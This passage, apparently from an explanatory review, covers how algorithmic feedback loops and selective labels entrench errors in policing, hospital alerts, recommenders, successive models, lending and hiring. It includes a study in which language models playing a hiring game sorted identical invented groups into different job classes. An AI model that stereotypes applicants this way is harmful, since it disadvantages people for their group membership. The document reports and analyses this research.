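Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over its past recorded incidents, each *a* days old. The parameter θ is the average number of further incidents that one incident sets off, and ω determines how fast this effect fades. If ω is 0.1, a week-old incident counts about half as much as a new one. Any crime that officers discover today therefore raises tomorrow's prediction for the same square.

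Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. The first run used the actual police records, which the algorithm's predictions did not affect. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. These disparities, the study's main figures, came from bias already in the records rather than from feedback.

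The second run added feedback. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, the simulation increased the crimes observed there by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later days. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares, relative to other squares, rose above its level in the first run. The article shows this in a graph and does not recalculate the racial disparities, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The assumed feedback is also mild, because squares that the algorithm never flags keep all their recorded crimes and a square it flags every day gains only 20%.

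The Markup (2021), a news organisation, notes that the study used PredPol's open-source algorithm, not the company's own predictions. Critics also questioned whether drug crime was a suitable test. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, replies that he and Lum chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent measure of it. He also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the software could predict drug crime. But the measure is rough, because the survey covers drug use, while police records of drug crime presumably include dealing.

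Ensign and colleagues built a stricter feedback loop with the same data and code. Each day, their simulated department visits one of two areas, chosen with probability proportional to PredPol's predictions, and records only the crimes it discovers there. Crimes occur at the estimated rates of drug use, and the algorithm trains on the previous 180 days. One pair consists of the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, and a randomly chosen area with seven. The first area has 99% of the pair's past records but only 61% of its drug use. The researchers simulated one year 300 times. PredPol's allocation varied widely between runs and did not settle at the first area's 61% share of drug use. It remained prone to runaway feedback when they added crimes reported by residents.

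They also simulated their urn model with a limited memory, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 days, the allocation still converged on sending all patrols to the area with more crime.

### Hospital alerts that change who survives

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang et al., 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly flags a patient and the doctors trust it, they may give palliative care instead of treatment. The patient then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction.

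The simulation uses 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly flags a survivor, the simulation changes the recorded outcome to death with a probability that represents the doctors' trust. The model retrains on the altered records, and the researchers test it on unaltered ones. The initial model flags 20% of survivors. With full trust, this false positive rate keeps rising over about 50 updates.

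A simplified calculation shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients would survive with ordinary care, and the model flags 180 of them. If all 180 die, the new records contain 720 survivors. A second model, trained only on these records, learns to flag patients like those 180. If the hospital sets the threshold so that this model also flags 20% of the recorded survivors, that adds another 144. In the next group of 1,000 patients, the second model will therefore flag 324 of the 900 who would survive with ordinary care, or 36%. A third model, trained the same way, will flag 49%. Each time, the false positive rate calculated from the hospital's records is 20%.

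The usual summary measure did not reveal the problem either. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, and it stayed stable in the simulation because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while flagging more of them.

Alerts that lead to effective treatment can also mislead later models. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Because treatment helps more of the patients who look very ill survive, a new model trained on their records underestimates how dangerous their symptoms are. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* also describes this effect.

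The researchers compared models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, meaning that each model flagged 90% of the patients who died. They measured specificity, the share of survivors each model did not flag. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% specificity, depending on how well the treatment worked and how often doctors followed the alerts. A model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% if its developers built it after the hospital had started using a model that predicted kidney injury. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

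In this simulation, accuracy falls because treatment saves lives, so lower accuracy does not by itself mean that patients are worse off. But patients could be harmed if the hospital acts on the new model. Suppose 60% of patients with certain symptoms would die without an alert and 30% with one. A model retrained on patients who received alerts predicts a 30% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only when the predicted risk is above 50%, it stops sending them for these patients and 60% die again, much as dropout returned when the school withdrew its help.

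Medicine also has selective labels. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates how research on diagnosed cases shapes later diagnosis. If doctors are more likely to recognise a disease in some patients than in others, the research can reinforce their errors, even without a retrained model.

### Recommendations that narrow

Recommender systems learn from clicks on items they recommended. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) links fairness to research on popularity bias and "rich-get-richer" effects, in which a system gives too much exposure to creators who are already well known. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender in which some feedback loops corrected errors and others sustained an imbalance, depending on what the platform learned and who left.

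A small deterministic simulation shows how a recommender can become trapped showing a user a narrow range of stories. A reader clicks on 20% of the sport stories a news site displays and 24% of the politics stories. After each round, the site squares the ratio of sport clicks to politics clicks and divides the next page in that proportion, which gives the topic with more clicks a larger share of the page than its share of clicks. If the first page is 60% sport, sport gets 56% of the clicks and makes up 61% of the second page. After seven rounds it fills more than 99% of the page. If the first page is 58% sport, politics fills more than 99% of the page after seven rounds instead.

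The reader clicks on a sixth fewer stories when the site settles on sport than when it settles on politics, so the site is trapped in a policy that is worse even by its own measure, clicks. The reader is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the first page. The site errs by counting clicks without adjusting for how often it displayed each topic.

If a site that shows almost only sport starts dividing a fifth of the page evenly between the topics, whatever the reader clicks, it settles at 88% sport. If it divides two fifths of the page this way, politics takes over and settles at 76%. A little exposure that doesn't depend on clicks widens what the reader sees, but the site needs more of it to end sport's dominance.

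### Models that learn from earlier models

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, study sequences in which each classifier learns from labels that the previous classifier assigned. Their main version contains no new real data, so it is a harsher setting than selective labels. In two of the tests, the classifiers decide whether the digit in an image is below five, and the digit's colour represents group membership.

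Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10–15%, and differences between the groups grew. Yet each classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when measured against its predecessor's labels. Small, accumulating copying errors can explain both results. If each classifier agrees with its predecessor on 99.7% of images and makes its errors at random, the fortieth copy agrees with the original labels on only about 89%.

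The paper reports that such damage can occur even when the original data are unbiased. In one of its tests, classifiers predicted gender using FairFace, a set of photographs balanced by race and gender. Within ten generations, accuracy fell from 57% to chance, and the accuracy gap between groups grew by ten percentage points. This is weak evidence about competent systems, because the first classifier was only slightly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The model that generated the training images also produced too few usable faces from most racial groups, so the first classifier did not learn from balanced images.

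In another version, the image generators also learned from their predecessors' output. The images became useless for training classifiers after 15 generations for the simpler digits, after 5 for the harder ones, and after 1 to 5 for faces. In one set of faces, the minority group disappeared. Researchers call this decline model collapse. In earlier work by Shumailov and others, models trained on their predecessors' output first lost rare material and eventually produced very similar outputs. Wyllie and colleagues note that the earlier studies found harm when there was too little real data. In their own tests, an equal mix of real and generated data greatly slowed the decline.

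A calculation shows how keeping or adding real data can prevent rare items from disappearing. Suppose 1% of a model's 1,000 training items are of a rare kind, and each model reproduces its training data with only random sampling error. If each model trains only on 1,000 items generated by the previous one, the rare kind has about a 60% chance of disappearing within 40 generations and over an 80% chance within 100. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add 1,000 generated items each time, the ten original rare items always remain. The rare kind's long-run share then stays close to 1%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. Adding fresh real items in every generation also prevents permanent loss. If the first model was wrong, however, keeping all the data makes its errors fade much more slowly, as in Hardt's analysis.

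### Searching many settings at once

Most simulations test a few versions of one loop. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches many combinations of settings, some under the developer's control and others describing how people respond. The tool simulates the system repeatedly for each combination until the average result is stable, then fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-run unfairness each setting explains.

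| System | Combinations and simulated runs | Measure of unfairness | Average change during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 and 6,844 | Difference in approval rates between white and Black applicants | Up by 3.2% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 and 1,780 | Difference in average scores between men and women | From 0.25% to 2.86% |
| Predictive policing | 105 and 2,304 | Differences between districts in the police attention they receive | From 0.74% to 21.5% |

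In the opioid simulation, patients who receive too little pain relief may visit more doctors, which raises their risk scores. The choice between two types of model explained 97% of the variation in how much the gap grew. In the lending simulation, the choice between maximising profit and requiring equal true positive rates explained 77%, and the profit-maximising lender did better.

The tool behind that lending result measures only how far unfairness rises above its starting level. A lender whose approval gap begins at 30 percentage points and stays there scores zero, while one whose gap rises from 5 points to 12 scores 7. The profit-maximising lender may therefore have added less unfairness without being the fairer of the two. The explained shares also depend on which values the researchers tried, because a setting will seem unimportant if they vary it only slightly.

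The tool can save time by testing a sample of combinations that includes every pair of values at least once. For lending, 33 combinations gave much the same ranking of settings as all 768, in six minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

### What drives the results

The effect of feedback depends partly on whether the system keeps its old data. When Adam and colleagues compared several ways of updating their hospital model, false positives rose fastest when each update used only the newest data, and refitting to the past year alone was also among the worst methods. False positives rose least when updates used both the original training data and all later records. Earlier research had recommended refitting to the past year because that adapted fastest when the same hospital changed its record system, so the best method for handling an outside change can still perform badly under feedback.

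The original hospital records were useful because the model had not yet influenced them. The old Oakland records were already misleading before the simulated loop began, so keeping them would prolong the error. An organisation needs to know how it obtained its old data before deciding whether to keep them.

The feedback loop is usually weaker when some data arrive regardless of what the model decides. In policing simulations by She and colleagues, police discovered 80–100% of crimes in flagged areas and 20–50% elsewhere. Higher discovery rates outside flagged areas made the allocation fairer, and differences in that rate explained 69% of the variation in unfairness. Higher rates inside flagged areas made the allocation less fair, but explained only about 5% of the variation. The fairest settings led to fewer discovered crimes, so whether an uneven allocation is a trap again depends on whether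 the goal is fairness or discovering crimes.

Real data help less if the model also changes who supplies them. Wyllie and colleagues mixed in real images but let the classifier's decisions change the balance of groups among those images, to represent people leaving a system that serves them badly. The real images slowed the overall decline but gave the classifier another way to widen the differences between groups.

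The strength of people's response has less consistent effects. In the hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues, false positives rose much less when doctors were sceptical. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, the damage depended on how often doctors followed the alerts and how well treatment worked, and no updating method worked in every case. In the lending simulations by She and colleagues, the size of the fall in credit score after a default explained only about 1.4% of the variation on its own.

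### Assumptions that real systems break

| Simulation | What it assumes | How a real system can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland, with feedback | Police always patrol flagged squares and record 20% more crime there | Officers may ignore the predictions, and patrols may deter crime |
| Hospital, wrong alerts | With full trust, every wrongly flagged patient dies | Doctors also examine the patient and can overrule the model |
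| Hospital, useful alerts | Doctors follow alerts, and treatment works, at rates the researchers set | Hospitals rarely know these rates in advance |
| Successive classifiers and generators | Generated data come only from the model immediately before | New data may come from many models |
| Lending | Credit scores change by random amounts around fixed averages | Other lenders and the wider economy also affect scores |

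These differences can make a simulation too pessimistic, for example when it leaves out doctors who overrule the model and so weaken the feedback loop. They can also make it too optimistic, since residents who report crime unevenly would weaken the correction that Ensign and colleagues expect from their reports.

Agreement between simulations adds little evidence if they share assumptions. She and colleagues compared their results with earlier analyses of lending by Liu, Dean and colleagues and of policing by Ensign and colleagues, and found them consistent. But they had used those same papers to model how borrowers and police records respond, so the comparison is not an independent test. They did not test their results against real outcomes, a step they consider extremely difficult and ethically questionable.

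## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

Because the experimenter sets the true payoff of every option, they can see directly when a participant's false belief persists. Unlike in a simulation, the participants, whether people or language models, choose how much to explore.

### How avoidance protects a false belief

In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect, in which low estimates last longer than high ones. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of people who wrongly distrust others, avoid them, and so never learn that they were wrong.

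In 2018 Rich and Gureckis studied a trap that also involves attention. Participants saw cartoon bees one at a time and chose whether to approach each one. They gained 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one. If they avoided a bee, they gained nothing and did not find out which kind it was. The bees varied in four features with two values each, and a combination of two features marked the dangerous ones. For example, bees with two legs and single wings might be dangerous, and all others friendly.

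These payoffs resemble the original lender's. If the four combinations of legs and wings are equally common, the possible rules pay as follows.

| Rule | Share of bees approached | Average points per bee |
|---|---|---|
| Approach every bee | 100% | 0 |
| Avoid all two-legged bees | 50% | 0.5 |
| Avoid only two-legged bees with single wings | 75% | 0.75 |

A participant who avoids all two-legged bees gives up a third of the available points. Every bee this participant approaches turns out to be friendly, so the participant never sees evidence that the rule is wrong.

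When participants learned a bee's type only by approaching it, many settled on a one-feature rule like this. When they also learned the types of the bees they avoided, most attended to both features. Rich and Gureckis found that the trap persisted even with several interventions that should have helped. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports two further eye-tracking experiments with 324 participants in total. In the first, many people again used a single feature and missed rewards.

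The trap may be hard to leave because exploration alone doesn't necessarily help. A participant who looks only at legs might try some two-legged bees. Half of these are friendly and half are dangerous, so trying one loses 1 point on average, and avoiding them looks right. The lender could probably have escaped the trap just by making more loans, but this participant also has to start looking at wings.

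Children seem less prone to such traps than adults. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, by Liquin and Gopnik, reports three studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. Exploring more also means approaching things that may turn out to be harmful.

### False stereotypes about identical groups

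Bai and colleagues showed that false beliefs can also form when early experiences are good. In their online game, participants visit a fictional city with four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, they choose one person from any group to help with a business. If the person helps, the participant earns a point, worth one cent. In the main version, members of every group help 90% of the time.

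The researchers first simulated the game with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each group, based on the results so far, and picks the group with the highest draw, so it still tries groups whose success rates are uncertain. Unlike a greedy learner, it reliably performs well over the long run. Its estimate of how often each group will help starts at 50%. One success raises the estimate for that group to 67% and a second to 75%, while the estimates for untried groups stay at 50%. The algorithm therefore tends to return to whichever group it happened to try first.

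People behaved similarly. In the larger of two experiments, which had 2,005 participants, those who chose for themselves spent about half of the rounds with one group, while others only watched. Afterwards, everyone estimated how often each group would help in 100 attempts.

| How participants met the groups | Estimates, from the group seen as best to the one seen as worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 32 |
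| Watched another participant's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 35 |
| Watched another participant's choices, with the results in shuffled order | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 32 |
| Met people at random, ten from each group | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 22 |

Ranking any four imprecise estimates produces a gap, so the last row is the right comparison. Letting people choose for themselves added about 10 points to a gap of 22. In the first experiment, with about 50 people in each condition, the gap was 44 points for those who chose and 17 for those who met people at random. The effect is real but considerably smaller in the larger sample.

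People who only watched someone else's choices formed at least as strong a false impression as those who made the choices. This finding matters most for retraining, because a new model fitted to an old system's records similarly inherits an uneven sample, even if it had no part in the decisions that produced it.

These participants were not trapped in the sense used here, because no other choice of groups would have earned them more. The harm fell on the neglected groups. In another version, the groups helped 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time, and participants mostly found the best one. The simulated learner's beliefs are also more reasonable than they look. For a group that helps 90% of the time, the learner's estimate averages 79% after five tries and 87% after 22. The first figure is lower mostly because the learner starts from a cautious estimate of 50%.

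### Language models in a hiring game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a hiring version of this game. The model acts as a consultant that fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of the four invented groups, and the model is told immediately whether its choice succeeded. The jobs fall into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples of each class. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

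The researchers measured how strongly each model sorted groups into job classes. Their index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one class. Each model played 30 games with each type of prompt. "Direct" in the table means the model answered without writing out its reasoning first.

| Decision-maker | Sorting index |
|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
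| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

An index of 1.39 corresponds to roughly 90% of each group's hires being in one class, with the rest spread evenly. The index for people corresponds to a share of about 76%.

Within each model family, newer and larger models sorted more. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on a standard test of social bias, which asks separate questions instead of following a series of decisions, tended to do worse in the hiring game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from early results and so stop exploring sooner. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold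 for later ones.

Two checks suggest that any initial preferences the models had among the invented names explain little of the sorting. The favoured group for each class varied from game to game about as much as it varied between people. Wu and colleagues also asked most of the models to fill single vacancies with no history, and combined 400 choices for each model and prompt. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which they compare with 0.25 for random hiring. But that benchmark applies to 40 hires, and random hiring over 400 would give only about 0.02. Some models therefore began with mild preferences, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest index when it answered directly.

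Labels with real associations have a much larger effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs, GPT-4o's index was 1.52 with direct answers. The pattern was much the same in every game, so the model was mostly repeating existing stereotypes. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025), a study of groups of interacting language-model agents, avoids this problem by identifying agents only by number, which produced nearly uniform ratings of who suited which job. When agents had short personal descriptions with nothing relevant to work, the ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.52.

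### Whether the models missed better choices

As in the game with people, sorting identical groups does not hurt the decision-maker's results. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each group was best at a different class of job. For each class, the four groups' success rates were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After 80 rounds, the figure was 26.2%.

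The test was hard because 40 rounds allow only two or three trials of each group in each class. Even a consultant who divided the trials equally and then named the group with the best record would be right only about a third of the time, or about 39% of the time with 80 rounds. The models did worse than that and did not improve with the extra rounds. But their errors lost few successes, since even choosing groups at random would produce only three fewer successes in 40 rounds than always choosing the best.

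### What reduced the sorting

Asking models to reason before answering usually lowered the index only slightly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not significantly reduce the index in three of the four models tested. The average indices were still 1.13 and 1.26 when refugee resettlement or assigning conscripts replaced the hiring story and the points were removed.

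Lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10% made a larger difference. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. The Thompson sampler shows why failure encourages exploration. One failure lowers its estimate for a group from 50% to 33%, which makes the untried groups look better. A success has the opposite effect. When the researchers set each job's success rate to GPT-4o's own estimate, which ranged from 6% to 87%, that model's index was 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

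Adding information about candidates also lowered the index. In the resettlement task, age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, while hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. When a success has several possible explanations, a model is less likely to attribute it to the person's group, particularly if the other explanations are plausible.

General appeals to fairness had mixed results. The most effective change was a bonus for variety equal to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job. The bonus brought the index for almost every model below the level of random hiring, although Gemini still heavily sorted groups into different jobs.

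This is unsurprising because the bonus is so large. For ten vacancies in one class, hiring evenly from the four groups earns a total bonus of 6.7, compared with 2.9 for hiring from only one group. Expected earnings from successful hires are 9 in both cases. The bonus rewards variety whether or not the model learns anything from it, although Wu and colleagues describe it as an incentive to explore. In another test, where each group actually suited a different class of job, the bonus lowered the success rate.

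### An agent that learns only from the calls it makes

In the hiring game, a model learns from the text of earlier rounds, while its parameters stay the same. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small model that does update its parameters from its own decisions. The model decides when to run an AI agent, which is expensive to run and can load "skills", packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. It estimates the chance that a run with the selected skills will pass at least one of the task's tests, and skips the run if that estimate is below 50%. In ordinary use it would learn only from the runs it allowed, so the results would be selective labels.

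The researchers logged 288 runs, covering 72 tasks with four sets of skills each, and 94 of the runs passed at least some tests. They trained the gate on about 70% of the tasks, then replayed the remaining runs while the gate updated its final layer as results came in. Because the log contained every result, they could hide the results of skipped runs or reveal a chosen share of them. The exploration rate is the chance of carrying out a run that the gate would have skipped. Accuracy here is the probability that the gate ranks a useful run above a useless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

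| Exploration rate | Ranking accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.557 | 0.077 |
| 5% | 0.582 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.591 | 0.091 |
| 20% | 0.608 | 0.086 |
| 50% | 0.674 | 0.095 |
| 100% | 0.745 | 0.065 |

Without exploration, the gate did little better than guessing. He and colleagues don't claim that results at neighbouring exploration rates differ significantly, and their table doesn't account for the extra runs that exploration requires. In their main test, the gate skipped 68% of runs. If it skipped the same share here, exploring 10% of the skipped runs would raise the share of runs carried out from 32% to about 39%, and exploring half would raise it to 66%. If the agent explored all of them, the gate would save no runs.

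The paper's main result is that the gate can skip 68% of runs while keeping 61% of the total reward. In that test, the gate was given the results of the runs it skipped, but a system in use would have to carry out those runs to get their results. The table therefore gives a better idea of how well the gate would learn in practice.

Some of the benefit of feedback probably comes from repetition. In 50 of the 72 tasks, all four sets of skills earned the same reward, so a gate that receives one result can often predict the others. He and colleagues acknowledge this overlap in their tests with other agents. The replay also had fewer than 90 runs, so it shows that missing results slow learning but not that the gate would stay inaccurate forever.

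### How far the parallel between people and machines goes

Rich and Gureckis argued in 2019 that machine-learning systems share many of the limits of human judgement, for many of the same reasons. One shared reason they gave is bias in how learners draw and evaluate conclusions. The bee task offers a way to test this comparison between people and machines.

Suppose a learner has approached three of the four kinds of bee, all except two-legged bees with double wings. Two-legged bees with single wings were dangerous, and bees with more legs were friendly whichever wings they had. A linear classifier that maximizes the gap between friendly and dangerous bees will separate them by legs alone, because some friendly bees have the same wings as the dangerous ones. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained for long enough without a penalty on large parameters. Both methods therefore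 predict that the untried kind is dangerous. Although they consider every feature, they learn the same one-feature rule that trapped the participants.

The parallel is weaker for escape. If the classifier's owner has it approach one two-legged bee with double wings, the bee is friendly, and refitting can then produce the correct rule. A person who ignores wings could approach the same bee and learn only that two-legged bees are sometimes friendly. Exploration should therefore help a model that records the relevant features more reliably than it helps people whose attention has narrowed. It would help less if the model's records left out a relevant feature.

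The experiments also differ from systems in use. Participants made a few dozen decisions for small rewards and saw each result immediately, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The consultant in the hiring game cannot reject everyone, so they always learn something. The bee task is closer to lending in this respect, because avoiding a bee reveals nothing.

Learning within a conversation may also do less harm than retraining, because each conversation starts afresh. If 1,000 separate consultants each favoured one of four groups at random for doctors' jobs, about 250 would favour each group. Each city would be sharply divided, but no group would be at a disadvantage everywhere. Bai and colleagues likewise distinguish the individual stereotypes their experiments produced from those a whole society shares. A company that gave all its agents a common memory, or trained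 one model on the records of a single early run, could instead apply the same accidental preference to every applicant.

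## Lending and hiring data on applicants who would have been rejected

A firm can find out most directly how its rejected applicants would have turned out by accepting some applicants at random. When no firm will do that, researchers can give more weight to the outcomes of accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, or compare applicants who happened to get strict assessors with those who happened to get lenient ones.

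### Randomly approved loans in Spain

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. The data cover 39,579 applications that Monedo accepted, 18,047 it rejected, and 1,967 it approved at random, including some from people it would normally have refused. Of the borrowers Monedo had chosen, 39% defaulted, meaning that they fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

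Most of Monedo's rejections were therefore correct. It historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, and at those rates an overall default rate of 66% implies that 73–84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted. The other 16–27% would have repaid, but the company could not tell who they were. (These figures are rough. The dataset contains about twice as many acceptances as rejections, and at that ratio the overall rate could not reach 66% even if every rejected applicant defaulted. The dataset presumably leaves out many rejections, or the random sample comes from a different period.)

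Kozodoi and colleagues compared the usual test of a new model, which uses only past borrowers, with the model's actual performance on the randomly approved loans. On those loans, the model's ranking accuracy (how reliably it rates defaulters as riskier than repayers) was about 0.80, and the usual test was typically off by 0.12. The default rate among the applicants the model rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates of 20–40%, was about 24%, and the usual test was typically off by 3.6 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the usual estimates as too optimistic.

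Their alternative fills in each rejected applicant's missing outcome at random, using the old model's predicted chance of default. If that chance was 70%, the computer records a default with probability 70%. It then tests the new model on borrowers and rejected applicants together, repeats the process many times with new draws, and averages the results. The method reduced the typical errors to 0.01 for ranking accuracy and 1.3 percentage points for the default rate.

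In simulations, the method was more accurate than the usual test even when the researchers badly corrupted the old model's predictions. But it can't detect errors in those predictions. The lender that stopped lending to group B would have filled in B's outcomes using its mistaken 70% repayment rate, and the test would have confirmed its policy.

### Guessing outcomes in order to train on them

Lenders can also guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add them to the training data, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine methods for correcting the training data, most of them forms of reject inference. Only four ranked better on average than ignoring the rejected applicants. The table shows results for three of the nine, measured on the randomly approved loans.

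| Training data | Ranking accuracy | Default rate among applicants rated safest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All rejected applicants added as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Accepted applicants reweighted to resemble all applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Some rejected applicants added with guessed outcomes | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last row shows the method Kozodoi and colleagues propose. It first excludes the rejected applicants who are most and least like past borrowers. A simple model then guesses outcomes for the rest, and the method keeps only the most confident guesses, choosing more predicted defaults than repayments. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until results on the new test stop improving.

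The gain is about 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. It is modest because the guesses come from a model that learned only from accepted applicants, so they add little new information about rejected ones. If that model is wrong about a group, the guesses will repeat its mistake. The method also leaves out the people least like past borrowers, about whom the lender knows least. Excluding them is reasonable because guesses about them are unreliable, but it makes reject inference least useful where a trap is most likely.

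### The value of better testing

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better testing is worth much more to a lender than better training. They consider a lender that uses test results to decide what share of applicants to accept. The average loan is $375 at 17.33% interest, so a borrower who repays in full returns $440. If the lender recovers half of the $440 after a default, it breaks even when about 30% of borrowers default. A lender that predicts a 28% default rate would expect to earn about $3 per loan, but if the true rate is 32%, it loses about $5 per loan.

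The paper reports a gain of $29.27 per loan and describes it as an 8% improvement in profit. The exact size is doubtful because $29.27 is about 8% of the amount lent, not of the profit, and it exceeds the paper's own maximum of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. The gain was also calculated from assumed loan terms, partly taken from American statistics, and no lender actually earned it. The corresponding gain from better training is $2.97 per loan.

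Better testing helps here mainly because the usual test underestimates defaults, so the lender accepts too many people. That mistake is expensive but doesn't trap the lender, because estimates that are too optimistic get corrected. The Spanish data contain much less evidence about the opposite mistake, refusing people who would have been profitable.

### Marginal applicants in South Africa

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) studied that opposite mistake directly. They worked with a South African lender that made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. The lender scored applicants with a statistical model, but branch staff made the final decision, and senior managers suspected that the staff were too strict.

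Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches divided their rejected first-time applicants into 705 who were clearly unsuitable and 787 who were marginal. A computer program told the officers to approve 325 of the marginal applicants, chosen at random, with higher odds for those with better credit scores. The officers had financial reasons to avoid risk, and they made loans to only 53% of the 325.

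Of these 172 borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 first-time borrowers whom the officers had approved in the usual way. The extra loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones. High interest made this possible, since borrowers on the standard terms owed 1.47 times what they had borrowed. If all loans were the same size, the lender would have recovered the money it lent with only 68% of borrowers repaying in full, even if the others had paid nothing. Staff costs would raise that figure, and Karlan and Zinman note that the exact profit depends on how one counts them.

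The lender was therefore turning away customers who would have earned it money. If officers had approved 53% of all 787 marginal applicants, they would have made roughly 420 extra loans, about 30% more than their ordinary lending to new customers. But the officers chose which of the 325 to approve, so the result applies to the best of the marginal applicants. The 705 whom they considered clearly unsuitable had no chance of a loan, so there is no data on how they would have repaid.

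Rejection also hurt the applicants. Karlan and Zinman surveyed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later and compared all those the program had selected with all those it had not. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have experienced hunger in the past month and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line. One likely reason is that a loan can cover a sudden expense, such as a car repair, that would otherwise keep someone from getting to work. Selected applicants had worse mental health, however, mainly because they reported more stress. Only about half of them received a loan, so the average effect on those who did was about twice as large as these differences.

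### A hiring model that favours uncertain candidates

Employers rarely interview people at random, so Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, had to estimate the missing outcomes from past decisions. They obtained 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

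The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to choose interviewees from the 39,947 applicants who arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. The first is a greedy learner. It predicts each applicant's chance of getting and accepting a job offer if interviewed, picks the applicants with the highest predictions, and retrains after every 100 applications. The second starts with the same predictions but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

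score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √[(*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ*V*⁻¹(*x* − *x̄*)]

Here *x* lists the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average of those characteristics in the training data, and *V* measures how much they vary in those data. The bonus is large for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, because it uses an estimate from the top of the plausible range for each applicant.

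Suppose the model's only input is which of two groups an applicant belongs to, and its training data contain 950 interviews with group A and 50 with group B. The formula gives A a bonus of 1 percentage point and B a bonus of 27. If the predicted chance of being hired is 20% for A and 10% for B, the scores are 21 and 37, so the model picks applicants from B. After about 150 more interviews with B, the bonuses are 3 and 13 points. If the company has still hired only 10% of the applicants it interviewed from B, both scores are about 23, and the model starts choosing from A again. If B's hiring rate had been higher than predicted, the model would have kept choosing from B. The greedy learner would have chosen only from A.

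The next table compares the two models with the company's recruiters. All three chose the same number of interviewees, and Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Women's share | Estimated share hired |
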